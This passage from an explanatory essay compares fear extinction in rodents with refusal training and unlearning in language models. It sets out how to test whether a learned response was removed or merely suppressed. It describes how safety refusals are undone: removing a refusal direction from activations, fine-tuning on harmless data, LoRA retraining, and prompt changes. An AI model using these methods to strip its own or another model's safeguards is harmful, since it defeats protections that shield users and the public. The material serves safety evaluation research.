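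On this view, the rats in the study by Myers and colleagues showed no relapse because their fear had never fully gone away. Suppose a rat freezes 70 per cent of the time in the extinction box and 72 per cent in another box. It shows almost no renewal, but it is still very frightened. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for erased fear by including a group without extinction, to measure how much fear there was to lose. The same mistake could be made with a language model that still complies with most harmful requests after weak refusal training, since a change of prompt can't raise its compliance much further.

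Maren was a party to this dispute, but most later evidence supports the same conclusion. *A NMDA Receptor Antagonist, MK-801 Impairs Consolidating Extinction* followed rats for 20 days and found that delayed extinction reduced freezing throughout, while early extinction did not differ significantly from no extinction. Charles, Moriarty and colleagues, in *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, say researchers now generally accept that early extinction is less durable. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms*, say instead that several laboratories have replicated the erasure result. Some experiments have succeeded, including one described below, but the failures make early extinction an unreliable way to remove fear.

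### Young animals

Age makes a more consistent difference. In studies of rats less than three weeks old, fear does not reappear after extinction, according to The Scientist's *Brain proteins make fears last*. Older animals have more *perineuronal nets*, meshes of sugar-coated proteins around some neurons. In *Perineuronal Nets Protect Fear Memories from Erasure* (2009), Gogolla and colleagues found that these nets form in the amygdala, a brain region central to fear, at about the age when extinction stops erasing fear. When they dissolved the nets in adults with an enzyme, extinction could erase fears the animals learned after the treatment.

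The timing of the enzyme mattered. The review *Perineuronal Nets in the CNS* reports that it did not work when the animals received it after learning the fear but before extinction. The nets therefore seem to affect how the brain first stores a fear, so dissolving them would not help someone who already has a phobia.

In *Selective Disruption of Perineuronal Nets in Mice Lacking Crtl1*, Poli, Viglione and colleagues (2023) tested the idea without the enzyme. They compared ten adult mice that lacked a protein needed to form proper nets with ten normal mice. Both groups learned to fear a tone equally well, but the mice with weakened nets lost the fear faster. At 7 and 42 days after extinction, they froze less to the tone, both in the extinction box and in the box where they had received the shocks.

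Several checks make damage an unlikely explanation. Mice with weakened nets that had no extinction still remembered the fear normally nine days after learning, so they were not simply forgetful. A separate experiment used pupil widening as a second measure of fear and found the same result. The mice's pupils also reacted normally to light.

The case for complete erasure is weaker. The main comparison showed that these mice froze less than normal mice, not that they froze no more than mice that never learned the fear. Part of the difference in the original box may also have been a response to the box itself, since the normal mice froze more there even before the tone. By the third tone of the renewal test at 42 days, the two groups no longer differed.

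### Extinction after a reminder

Early extinction would be hard to use in treatment even if it worked, because few people see a therapist within an hour of a trauma. In 2009, Marie Monfils and colleagues reported a method that avoids this problem. *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* describes how they played rats the feared tone once and began extinction 10 or 60 minutes later. Fear then did not return in any of the usual tests. The method is based on the theory of *reconsolidation*, which holds that recalling a memory makes it changeable for a few hours, until the brain stores it again. Extinction during that time might rewrite the old memory instead of adding a new one. Guo and colleagues report that a gap of six hours was too long, as the theory predicts.

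The following year, Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported the same effect in people who had learned to expect a mild shock to the wrist after seeing a coloured square. Extinction 10 minutes after a reminder seemed to prevent the fear from returning.

Other researchers have had mixed results. In *Learned together, extinguished apart*, 12 rats that got a reminder before extinction froze significantly less 24 days later than 10 rats that got extinction alone. But Chalkia and colleagues failed to reproduce Schiller's result in two 2020 papers, one of them a replication with its methods registered in advance. The published reviews of *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* cite both papers. *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* (Ponnusamy, Zhuravka and colleagues, 2016) lists four other studies in rodents or people with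 results opposite to those of Monfils and colleagues.

Ponnusamy and colleagues found a lasting effect, but their experiment also cast doubt on the explanation. They gave 69 rats four pairings of tone and shock, then divided the rats into five groups.

| Group | Rats | Treatment | Fear 1 day after treatment | Fear 21 days after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extinction | 15 | Time in the extinction box without tones | High | High |
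| Standard extinction | 12 | 53 tones, three days after learning | Reduced | About as high as with no extinction |
| Reminder first | 13 | 3 tones, a 10-minute break, then 50 tones | Reduced | Still reduced |
| Reminder last | 15 | 50 tones, a 10-minute break, then 3 tones | Reduced | Still reduced |
| Early extinction | 14 | 53 tones, 10 minutes after learning | Reduced | Still reduced |

A reminder given after extinction worked as well as one given before, even though it came too late to make the memory changeable during that extinction. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that two separate sessions give the rat more varied practice, which makes the extinction learning easier to recall. If so, the original fear could still be there but more strongly suppressed. All the tests took place in the extinction box, so the experiment doesn't show whether fear would have returned elsewhere.

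A second experiment gave the reconsolidation theory some support. When the researchers tested rats about three hours after extinction, fear had fallen in every extinction group except the one given the reminder first. We would expect this if the old memory keeps working until the brain stores the changed version. The human volunteers in *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* showed a similar pattern. Each learned to fear two cues and was reminded of only one. Fear of both cues returned in the group tested after six hours, but in the group tested after 24 hours, fear returned only for the cue without a reminder.

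The age of the memory seems to matter as well. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, found that a reminder alone did not stop 30-day-old fear from returning in mice. Mice that had also explored an unfamiliar arena for five minutes, two hours before the reminder, showed no significant spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement. The study used different mice for each of these three tests, so one test could not weaken the fear before the next. After ordinary extinction, the fear returned in all three.

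None of these studies shows that fear has been completely removed from an adult. The best ones show that fear can become much less likely to return, which is valuable in treatment whatever the mechanism. But a method that works in one laboratory and fails in another probably depends on conditions nobody has yet identified.

### Separating the explanations

Each explanation for a missing response predicts something different about further tests.

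| Explanation | How to check it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Compare the treated subject with a never-trained reference on every test | No difference, including in how fast they learn the material |
| Stronger suppression | Use a stronger or different kind of test | The response returns in at least one of them |
| Weak test | Run the same test where the learning has certainly survived | The test misses it there too |
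| Damaged subject | Test other knowledge and the ability to learn | The subject does badly at these too |

A *positive control* is a test on a case where the learning has certainly survived. In Ponnusamy and colleagues' experiment, the positive control was the rats given standard extinction, whose fear did return. In the human experiment, it was the cue without a reminder, tested in the same people as the cue with one.

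A positive control also shows how much a negative result is worth. Suppose a tester begins by thinking it equally likely that the learning has gone or survived. The test detects surviving learning with probability s and never gives a false alarm. If nothing comes back, the probability that the learning has survived is

(1 − s)/(2 − s)

Suppose a tester starts out thinking it equally likely that fine-tuning hid the knowledge or removed it, and the test then recovers nothing. If s is the probability that the test recovers hidden knowledge, the probability that the knowledge is still there is (1 − s)/(2 − s). If s is 0.9, this is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. If s is 0.3, it is 0.7/1.7, or about 41 per cent, so the result should hardly change what the tester believes. To estimate s, the tester could run the test on 20 models known to have hidden knowledge and count how many times it recovers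 the knowledge.

Adding tests helps only if they can miss surviving learning for different reasons. With an s of 0.6, one negative result leaves a 29 per cent chance that the learning has survived. A second negative result from an independent test reduces this to 14 per cent. But if the second test always misses what the first one misses, the chance stays at 29 per cent. Retraining a model on two similar sets of questions is therefore less informative than combining retraining with a change of task.

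The analysis can also make a test too weak. Charles and colleagues extinguished fear in rats either one day or 27 days after learning. At the first tone of the renewal test, all 16 rats in the one-day group and 14 of the 16 in the 27-day group froze more in the box where they had been shocked than in the extinction box. By the fourth tone, the difference between the boxes had disappeared. Averaging over a longer test could have hidden most of the renewal.

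A rise that isn't statistically significant may still be real. If ten animals freeze 5 percentage points more than before, with a standard error of 6, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −9 to 19 points, so the experiment hasn't ruled out a return of 15 points. A significant rise in fear in the untreated group but not in the treated one doesn't show that the groups differ, since the two rises could be almost the same size. *Learned together, extinguished apart* avoided this problem by also comparing the groups directly. Huang and colleagues relied mainly on changes within each group, which makes their evidence weaker.

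### Models that resist retraining

Methods meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult can produce a negative result without removing anything, as RepNoise did until Deeb and Roger searched more widely for training settings. Another method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), trains a model against simulated attempts to undo its safeguards. Deeb and Roger note that TAR's developers found it vulnerable to fine-tuning that changes only a small number of weights, so a tester should try both full fine-tuning and training a small add-on such as LoRA. If nothing comes back with either, teaching the model harmless new material, as in the savings tests, will show whether it has become slow to learn in general.

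A particular test can also fail to recover hidden knowledge because the hiding is too scattered. Deeb and Roger point out that if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others, even though they were all still there. Their positive control, in which they deliberately hid birthdays in a model and then recovered them, doesn't cover this case because one round of training hid all the birthdays.

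Severe damage causes a different problem by making negative results uninterpretable. If a model does no better than guessing on any subject, its failure on the forbidden one is little evidence of what unlearning did. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left TAR out of their comparison in *Deep Ignorance* partly because earlier studies had found that TAR made models less fluent and harmed unrelated abilities. A damaged model can still yield positive evidence, as when Deeb and Roger recovered dates from a model that RMU had badly impaired.

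A tester could check for both problems by putting a positive control inside the treated model. Before unlearning, the tester would teach the model some invented facts and train it to withhold them, using a method that retraining is known to reverse. After unlearning, the tester would try to recover both the invented facts and the real target. If only the invented facts come back, general damage and general resistance to training are poor explanations for the target's absence. If neither comes back, the test itself has probably failed. The invented facts would have to be far enough from the forget set that unlearning was unlikely to remove them too.

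### Models that never saw the material

*Deep Ignorance* shows how a model behaves when it lacks the knowledge from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had filtered out documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. A looser version used a second program in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged.

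The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about biological threats, they scored at chance when the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, and somewhat better when the prompt listed all four options.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Such safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps.

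The contrast was even clearer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which should not teach them about biological threats. The filtered models' scores on the subject stayed the same, but models treated with *circuit breaking*, which scrambles the activations that harmful text produces, quickly regained their knowledge. Because the filtered models didn't improve, the Wikipedia text can't have supplied the answers, so circuit breaking must have left the knowledge in place.

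Even a model that never learned the material can appear to recover it if the test is poor. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent on the original set of biology questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. Even so, directly adjusting the filtered models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount. It did not do so when the models had to judge each answer separately, so the researchers suspect the adjustment taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

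To try to strengthen the filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on deliberately false documents about biological threats. They expected these to make the true facts harder to learn, but the models' scores often went up. This was another false alarm, because false documents should not teach correct answers. The researchers think the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the questions.

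The filtered models did well on a set of 1,000 questions when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstract, although no model resisted fine-tuning combined with the abstract. Blocking the use of such information may be an advantage for safety, but it is evidence against removal, because a model that never learned a fact should still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it. An unlearned model that can't do so is either suppressing the answer or damaged.

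O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, a rare matched pair for testing the removal of knowledge learned in pretraining. A tester can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, then give it and a filtered model the same further training. The comparison is imperfect because the filters also removed much harmless biology. A model that had lost only the dangerous facts would still have that background, so it might relearn them faster than a filtered model could learn them. The pair is also less suitable for studying refusals, because neither model has been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

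## Looking for the old learning inside the brain and the network

When no behavioural test brings a response back, a researcher can still look for the old learning directly in the cells of a brain or the weights and activations of a network. This can find learning that behavioural tests miss, but it also produces false positives. Like those tests, it needs a comparison with a brain or network that was never trained to give the response.

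### Switching on the cells that learned

The zoologist Richard Semon proposed that learning activates a small group of brain cells and causes lasting changes in them, and that a later cue revives the memory by reactivating them. *What is memory?* gives the theory in its modern form. Neuroscientists can now tag these cells. They give an animal a gene that switches on only in active neurons, often with a drug in its food to keep the gene off outside the learning session. Neurons active during learning then make a light-sensitive protein, so light from an optical fibre can later make them fire.

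In 2015, Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues used this method on mice that had lost a memory. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* describes the experiment. The mice learned to fear a box and were immediately injected with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, need new proteins to stay strengthened after learning. The mice later showed no sign of remembering, but shining light on the tagged cells brought the memory back.

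According to *Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes*, some researchers take this result as evidence that brains don't store memories at synapses. In *What is memory?*, Ryan, Tonegawa and Michele Pignatelli argue that the connections between the tagged cells store the memory.

The light replaces the signals that normally lead from the box to the tagged cells, so a mouse could respond to the light even if that part of the memory had gone. If it does respond, the path from those cells to the fear response must have survived. An experimenter also needs to test mice whose cells were tagged in a harmless box, in case firing any such group of cells frightens a mouse.

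Ryan's mice had amnesia caused by a drug, which is different from extinction. In *Extinction-restraint intervention eradicates fear memory encoded in BLA engram cells*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tagged cells in the amygdala while mice heard three tones that ended in shocks. The mice then heard 12 tones a day without shocks for three days. When the researchers activated the tagged cells with light after extinction, the fear returned.

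Stray shocks after extinction seemed to reactivate the cells that were active during learning. Twelve mice got three shocks after extinction and 12 got none, and the shocked mice froze more to the tone the next day. Their brains also showed more overlap between the cells tagged during learning and the cells active at the test. However, Li and colleagues compared 20 brain slices per group from only five mice. Slices from the same mouse tend to be similar, so treating them as 20 separate results exaggerates the statistical certainty. The unshocked mice had also spent their session the day before the test in the test box, while the shocked mice got their shocks elsewhere.

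The title's claim that the treatment "eradicates" fear is based on another group of mice, which the researchers confined in a narrow tube for six hours after each extinction session. Their fear did not return after the stray shocks. But inactive cells can still hold a memory, as the amnesic mice showed. A stronger test of eradication would be to activate the tagged cells in the confined mice and see whether the mice froze.

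### Separate cells for fear and extinction

Lacagnina, Brockway and colleagues (2019), in *Distinct hippocampal engrams control extinction and relapse of fear memory*, tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. They found that extinction made the cells that had been active during the original learning less active and activated a second group. They then used light to turn each group on or off.

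| Cells | Change | Effect on fear |
|---|---|---|
| Active during learning | Switched on | More fear |
| Active during extinction | Switched off after extinction | More fear |
| Active during extinction | Switched on | Less fear, and no spontaneous recovery |

The results fit the separate-storage view of extinction, because the original fear cells could still produce fear and the extinction cells could hold it back. *Prefrontal-hippocampal interactions supporting the extinction of emotional memories* suggests that the suppression may instead begin with the prefrontal cortex inhibiting the fear cells directly. The extinction cells may then form only because the animal notices that the box has become safe. In both explanations, the fear cells keep their ability to produce fear.

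Later experiments linked these cells to relapse. In *Input associativity underlies fear memory renewal*, renewal in mice reactivated amygdala cells that had taken part in the original learning. *Hippocampal ensembles regulate circuit-induced relapse of extinguished fear* used a drug instead of light to control tagged cells in rats. Reactivating the hippocampal fear cells was enough to cause relapse, while reactivating cells tagged during recall of extinction reduced it.

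Some evidence doesn't fit the idea of two memories that simply compete. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* describes an experiment in which making the original cells more active during extinction prevented later renewal. It also cites evidence that extinction lastingly reduces old fears only if it reactivates the original cells. Extinction may therefore change a memory more when that memory is active.

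### Do the synapses go back to normal?

If extinction only added a second memory, the synapses that learning strengthened would stay strong. *The Basolateral Amygdala* (Sepahvand, Power and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that some of them weaken. Kim and colleagues found that learning to fear a tone strengthened the synapses that carry sound information from the thalamus to the amygdala, and that extinction returned them to their starting strength. After extinction, the synapses also had fewer receptors on their surfaces. Blocking the removal of receptors prevented extinction, so the weakening seems to be part of how extinction works.

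However, Sepahvand and colleagues cite a study that tagged the individual cells responding to the tone and found that these cells stayed strengthened after extinction. In another study, extinction silenced some of the original cells and changed the inhibitory synapses around their cell bodies, which looks like suppression at the level of single cells.

These results may be compatible, because an average over many synapses can hide changes in a few. Suppose learning doubles the strength of 10 synapses out of 100, from 1 to 2, which raises the average to 1.1. If extinction weakens the other 90 to about 0.89, the average returns to 1 while the original 10 stay as strong as they were after learning. Extinction may also involve both mechanisms, as Sepahvand and colleagues suggest.

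A memory may survive even when its synapses have been weakened. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues, who taught rats to associate a shock with light stimulation of the sound inputs to the amygdala. A pattern of light that weakens synapses turned the memory off, and a pattern that strengthens them turned it back on. The strengthening pattern contained no information about the shock, so something specific to the old learning had apparently survived. This conclusion holds only if the same strengthening would not frighten rats that had never had a shock.

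Researchers may also be looking in only one of several places where a fear memory is stored. Sepahvand and colleagues report that long-term fear memories depend partly on the sensory areas of the cortex, so extinction could completely reverse the changes in one amygdala pathway while traces remain elsewhere.

### Reading and changing activations

Researchers can read every weight in a language model and repeat an experiment on identical copies. But they usually can't tell what a weight does by looking at it, so they use indirect methods.

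A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. To look for a deleted date, a researcher would record the activations for many questions about dates, train the probe to predict the right year, and test it on questions it hadn't seen. The separate test matters because a model has thousands of activations at each layer, so a probe trained on only a few hundred questions can fit even random answers.

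*Ablation* means switching off part of a network, for example by setting some activations to zero. If this restores a forgotten answer, that part may have been suppressing it. *Activation patching* means copying activations from one run into another. A researcher can give the original and unlearned models the same question, copy the original's activations at one layer into the unlearned model, and let its later layers finish. A correct answer shows that the later layers can still use those activations.

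But the copied activations may already contain the answer. The researcher can check by copying them into a never-trained reference too. If the reference also answers correctly, the experiment provides little evidence about what the unlearned model has kept. This control serves the same purpose as shining light on cells tagged while the animal was in a harmless box.

A probe that finds nothing can also mislead, because information can be in the weights without affecting the activations. Suppose one unit in a network adds support for the answer "1948" to a question about when the World Health Organization was founded. The unit's activation is

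h = max(0, x − b)

where x is the input it gets from the question and b is its threshold. The unit adds 4h to the score for "1948". With x at 1 and b at 0, it adds 4. If there is one other possible answer with a score of 0, the model gives "1948" a probability of about 98 per cent.

Now suppose unlearning raises the threshold to 2. The unit's activation is then zero, so it adds nothing to the score and the two answers are equally likely. If the activations contain no other clue, a probe can only guess. But the weight is still 4, so lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes the activation 0.5, adds 2 to the score, and brings the probability back to 88 per cent. A reference model with the same raised threshold but a weight of zero would have identical activations, but lowering its threshold would leave the two answers equally likely.

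A successful probe has the opposite limitation. It shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it.

### Refusal and toxicity training

In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues found something very like the raised threshold in GPT-2, a small but real language model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, they identified parts of the model that promoted toxic words, then used direct preference optimization to train it to prefer non-toxic text. The training hardly changed those parts, but small changes elsewhere shifted the model's activations so that they triggered those parts less strongly. When the researchers made a few of those parts easier to trigger, the toxic language returned.

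*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) revised the earlier explanation but did not show that the old mechanisms were gone. It examined GPT-2 and three larger models, and found that reduced activity in the most toxic neurons explained only 2.5 to 24 per cent of the training's effect. The rest came from small shifts across many neurons. A tester who checks only the most toxic neurons could therefore miss most of the suppression.

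In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared models' activations on harmful and harmless requests and used the average difference to find a direction in activation space. Removing that direction made models answer requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Removing the direction didn't teach the models the answers, so refusal training had left their ability to comply largely intact.

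*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) then reported several independent directions that could control refusals. If a model still refuses after a tester removes one direction, another may be responsible, so the failed edit is weak evidence that the model can no longer comply.

### Neurons that mask an answer

*Erase or Hide?* asks whether unlearning weakens the neurons that support an answer or strengthens neurons that oppose it. Its measure of a neuron's influence is

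A = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the answer to be forgotten. The second factor is how much P changes for a small change in h. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and P rises by 0.05 for each unit of activation, its influence is 0.1. A neuron whose activity lowers P has a negative influence.

The researchers compared these influences before and after unlearning in Llama 3.2, a model with three billion weights. If unlearning removed the knowledge, it should mainly reduce the positive influences. With most methods they tested, the negative influences grew more than the positive ones shrank. Gradient ascent with a retain set reduced positive influence only in the last layers. The neurons that opposed the answer appeared mostly in the parts of the attention layers that decide which tokens to link.

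The measure has a bias, although the bias doesn't explain this result. When P is close to zero, small changes in a neuron barely affect P. For a choice between two answers, a small change in score changes P in proportion to P(1 − P), which falls from 0.25 when P is 0.5 to about 0.01 when P is 0.01. Positive influence can therefore shrink just because the answer has become unlikely, which would make hidden learning look as if it had been removed.

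A second measurement suggests more directly that knowledge had survived. The *logit lens* applies a model's final step, which turns activations into word scores, to the activations of earlier layers. The researchers used it to measure how often those layers favoured the right answer over a random wrong one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. After gradient ascent with a retain set, layers 18 to 27 favoured the right answer only about 20 per cent of the time. As with a model that gets every question wrong, a score so far below chance means that the activations still contained information about the answer.

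The researchers then developed SSIUU, an unlearning method that penalises changes in negative influence, so training has to reduce the support for an answer instead. With this method, the logit lens gave results close to 50 per cent. Removal would produce this result, but so would the raised threshold in the earlier example.

They also retrained the models, either on a tenth of the forget set or on 1,000 general instructions. The questions were about celebrities, and each had three options. The table gives the percentage answered correctly after retraining, excluding any forget-set questions used in the retraining.

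| Unlearning method | Llama, part of forget set | Llama, general instructions | Qwen, part of forget set | Qwen, general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68 | 17 | 53 | 64 |
| Training to refuse | 32 | 15 | 48 | 36 |
| RMU | 53 | 14 | 42 | 24 |
| SSIUU | 15 | 13 | 5 | 13 |

These figures are uncertain, and some may reflect only guessing. The forget set had only about 33 questions, and the test used only those the unlearned model had got wrong, so every model started at zero. A model that knew nothing and guessed again would get about a third right. The 68 per cent for gradient ascent is well above that, but the 32 per cent for the refusing Llama model is not, and none of the table's Llama results after general instructions exceeds a third.

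The same selection makes SSIUU's low scores hard to interpret. A model that repeats its old wrong answers scores zero, whether or not it still stores the right ones. The scores show that the model's answers were stable under retraining, which is useful for safety, but not that the knowledge was removed.

On TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, the researchers scored how closely the models' answers matched the originals. Retraining on a tenth of the forget set raised the score of the model trained to refuse from 20 to 87, close to the 90 it had before unlearning. The gradient-ascent model reached 49 and the SSIUU model 32. This agrees with Yoon and colleagues' finding that refusals are easier to reverse than unlearning, though the comparison doesn't include a model never trained on the forget set.

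A direct test of the masking explanation would be to switch off the neurons that gained negative influence and see whether the answers return. Switching off the same number of random neurons would check whether general disruption has the same effect. The presence of these opposing neurons doesn't by itself show hidden knowledge, since training a model against an answer it never knew could also produce them.

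### How far to trust the tools

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the likelihood that some would appear significant by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks has the same problem. Probes, attribution methods like the one in *Erase or Hide?*, and even experiments that change a network's activity can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. For unlearning, one alternative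 would be a never-trained model put through the same unlearning procedure.

Two leading laboratories have also become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) described how Google DeepMind's team moved from full reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar move at Anthropic, towards work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating activations into text was going better. Anthropic now uses such tools to monitor deployed models, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

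Lindsey explains that these tools are increasingly needed because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A monitor that reads activations could catch an old behaviour as it returns, even if the model's written reasoning didn't mention it. But it can't detect learning that remains in the weights without affecting the activations. A tester still has to try to bring that learning out by changing the prompt, altering the activations or retraining the model.

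## Choosing tests for refusal training and for unlearning

Refusal training targets what a model tends to do and unlearning targets what it knows, so the same test result can mean success for one and failure for the other. Suppose a model declines to write a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving away their passwords, but can still explain to a security trainer how such emails work. This is usually what a developer wants from refusal training, but it means that an attempt to unlearn the subject has failed. Tests of refusal training need to check whether the model's old readiness to comply survives despite the refusals.

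Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, show how easily unsafe behaviour can return after refusal training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 256 extra refusals, after which it gave no unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless instructions, and 85.7 per cent of its answers were unsafe. Its score on a general knowledge test also fell, but only from 66 to 52 per cent. When they used 10,000 extra refusals instead of 256, 59.6 per cent of its answers were still unsafe after the harmless fine-tuning.

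The model had not lost its refusals either. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero, and starting each answer with an apology cut it from 85.7 to about 35 per cent. The model seems to have kept both the ability to refuse and the tendency to answer unsafely, and a little training could switch it between them. Guo and colleagues did not report giving the same ten examples to a model without refusal training, so it isn't clear how much the quick recovery depended on the earlier refusals.

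### The tests in order

1. Name the target, and decide in advance which results would count as failure. For refusal training, the target is complying with a certain kind of request. For unlearning, it is a list of facts or an ability.
2. Build or approximate the never-trained reference.
3. Confirm that the behaviour has gone in the kind of prompt that the safety fine-tuning used.
4. Change the language, format, task or role around the request.
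5. Train the model on unrelated data, and test it at several points along the way.
6. Retrain it on part of the target and test the rest. For refusal training, this means teaching it to comply with one kind of harmful request and testing another kind.
7. Retrain it on the target itself and compare its speed with the reference's.
8. Inspect its activations and weights.

Prompt changes come first because they take little effort and teach the model very little. Later tests give the model more help, so they are more sensitive but easier to misread. At the extreme, Ren and colleagues describe attacks that adjust the numbers representing a prompt until the model produces the desired text. These attacks can elicit answers the model never learned. If a behaviour returns at step 4 and the reference shows no similar rise, removal has already failed, and a developer who only wanted to know whether it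 had worked can stop testing.

Steps 5 to 7 change the weights, so each must start from a fresh copy of the model. If unrelated training had already restored a third of the answers, for example, a relearning test on the same copy would start with those answers, and the experimenter couldn't tell how much of the relearning speed came from the original learning. Each test should also start with a new optimizer, as in Zhou's experiment. With four groups of models and three repetitions, the three tests take 36 training runs. Steps 4 and 8 don't change the weights, so they can share a copy.

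### Building the comparison groups

The four groups are the original model, the treated model, the never-trained reference, and the original model after an equal amount of training on irrelevant data. The last group shows the effect of further training alone. The reference goes through the same refusal training or unlearning as the treated model, but an untreated copy is also worth keeping because it shows how a model answers when it never learned the material.

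A reference model for refusal training is hard to build because a model that learns to answer harmless requests will probably answer many harmful ones too, even if its instruction data contains no harmful requests. The tester would have to start from the same pretrained model and include refusals from the beginning of instruction training, so that the model has little chance to develop a habit of complying with harmful requests.

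A different model that happens to refuse well is a poor substitute, because differences from pretraining can persist through identical later training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), two models differed in this way. With one prompt, the model pretrained on extra material about AI alignment gave misaligned answers 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model with ordinary pretraining data.

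*Safety Pretraining* (2025) offers a partial stand-in. Its models had safety training from pretraining onwards, and they kept refusing after fine-tuning on school mathematics, while models given safety training only during instruction training became much less safe. The safety-pretrained models may never have fully acquired the habit of complying, or they may have acquired it and learned to refuse more firmly.

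For unlearning, the reference is a model retrained without the data to be forgotten, or a stand-in that takes less compute to produce. A copy made by training the original model to imitate such a reference is not a suitable reference itself, because it may still relearn quickly, as Lee and colleagues' bilingual model did.

Testers also need more than one retrained reference model. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) retrained theirs several times and found that the probabilities of individual answers often shifted noticeably between versions. They also tested the retrained reference against a set of fixed pass marks for unlearning, and it passed in only one of 45 cases. A tester who had applied those marks only to unlearned models would have blamed the unlearning methods for the failures.

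### Checking the measurement

A low score after unlearning is weak evidence of forgetting until the tester has checked that the original model scores well on the same test. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people and then made the models unlearn some of these facts. In an early version of the study, a software fault shifted the positions of words in some prompts, and GPT-2 scored only 38 per cent on facts it had learned perfectly. A tester could easily have mistaken that score for forgetting.

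Kaleem also compared methods only where they had done similar amounts of damage. Otherwise, a method can appear to remove more just because it has done more damage. A model qualified once it gave no more than 15 per cent of the cities it was meant to forget, kept at least 80 per cent of its accuracy on the other people, and became no more than 20 per cent worse at predicting ordinary text. Gradient ascent with a retain set never met all three conditions in either model.

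The change of context at step 4 has to be large enough to affect the result. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, made models unlearn facts about invented authors in one language and questioned them in others. Forgetting carried over best between languages that shared a script and family. Adding a single direction to the activations then recovered 50 per cent of the unlearned knowledge in one model and 90 per cent in another. One direction can hardly contain the details of many different authors, so most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the model.

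A smaller change can fail to reveal knowledge the model still has. *RA²* (2026) put a harmless exam question before questions on dangerous biology. The unlearned model's accuracy went from 29.3 to 29.6 per cent, where guessing would give about 25, so the unlearning appeared to hold. The accuracy of a version of the same model unlearned with RMU also hardly changed, from 27.3 to 27.7 per cent, even though Doshi and Stickland had restored nearly all the biology score of a similar RMU model by training it on web text. A negative result from the harmless-question test is therefore little evidence that the knowledge is gone.

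### A worked example for refusal training

Suppose a model readily writes phishing emails, and its developer trains it to refuse requests for them in ordinary English chat. The numbers in the table are all invented and, unless labelled otherwise, show the percentage of these requests that the model complies with.

| Test | Original | Refusal-trained | Never-trained | Irrelevant training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
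| Ordinary chat | 92 | 1 | 1 | 91 |
| The same request within a task using tools | 90 | 24 | 4 | 89 |
| After training on harmless instructions | 93 | 61 | 12 | 92 |
| After retraining to write fake reviews | 95 | 88 | 35 | 94 |
| With the refusal direction removed from the activations | 92 | 85 | 30 | 91 |
| Steps of retraining needed to reach 80% compliance | 0 | 15 | 60 | 0 |
| Steps needed to learn a new, harmless format | 40 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
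| Questions about phishing answered correctly (%) | 78 | 77 | 77 | 78 |

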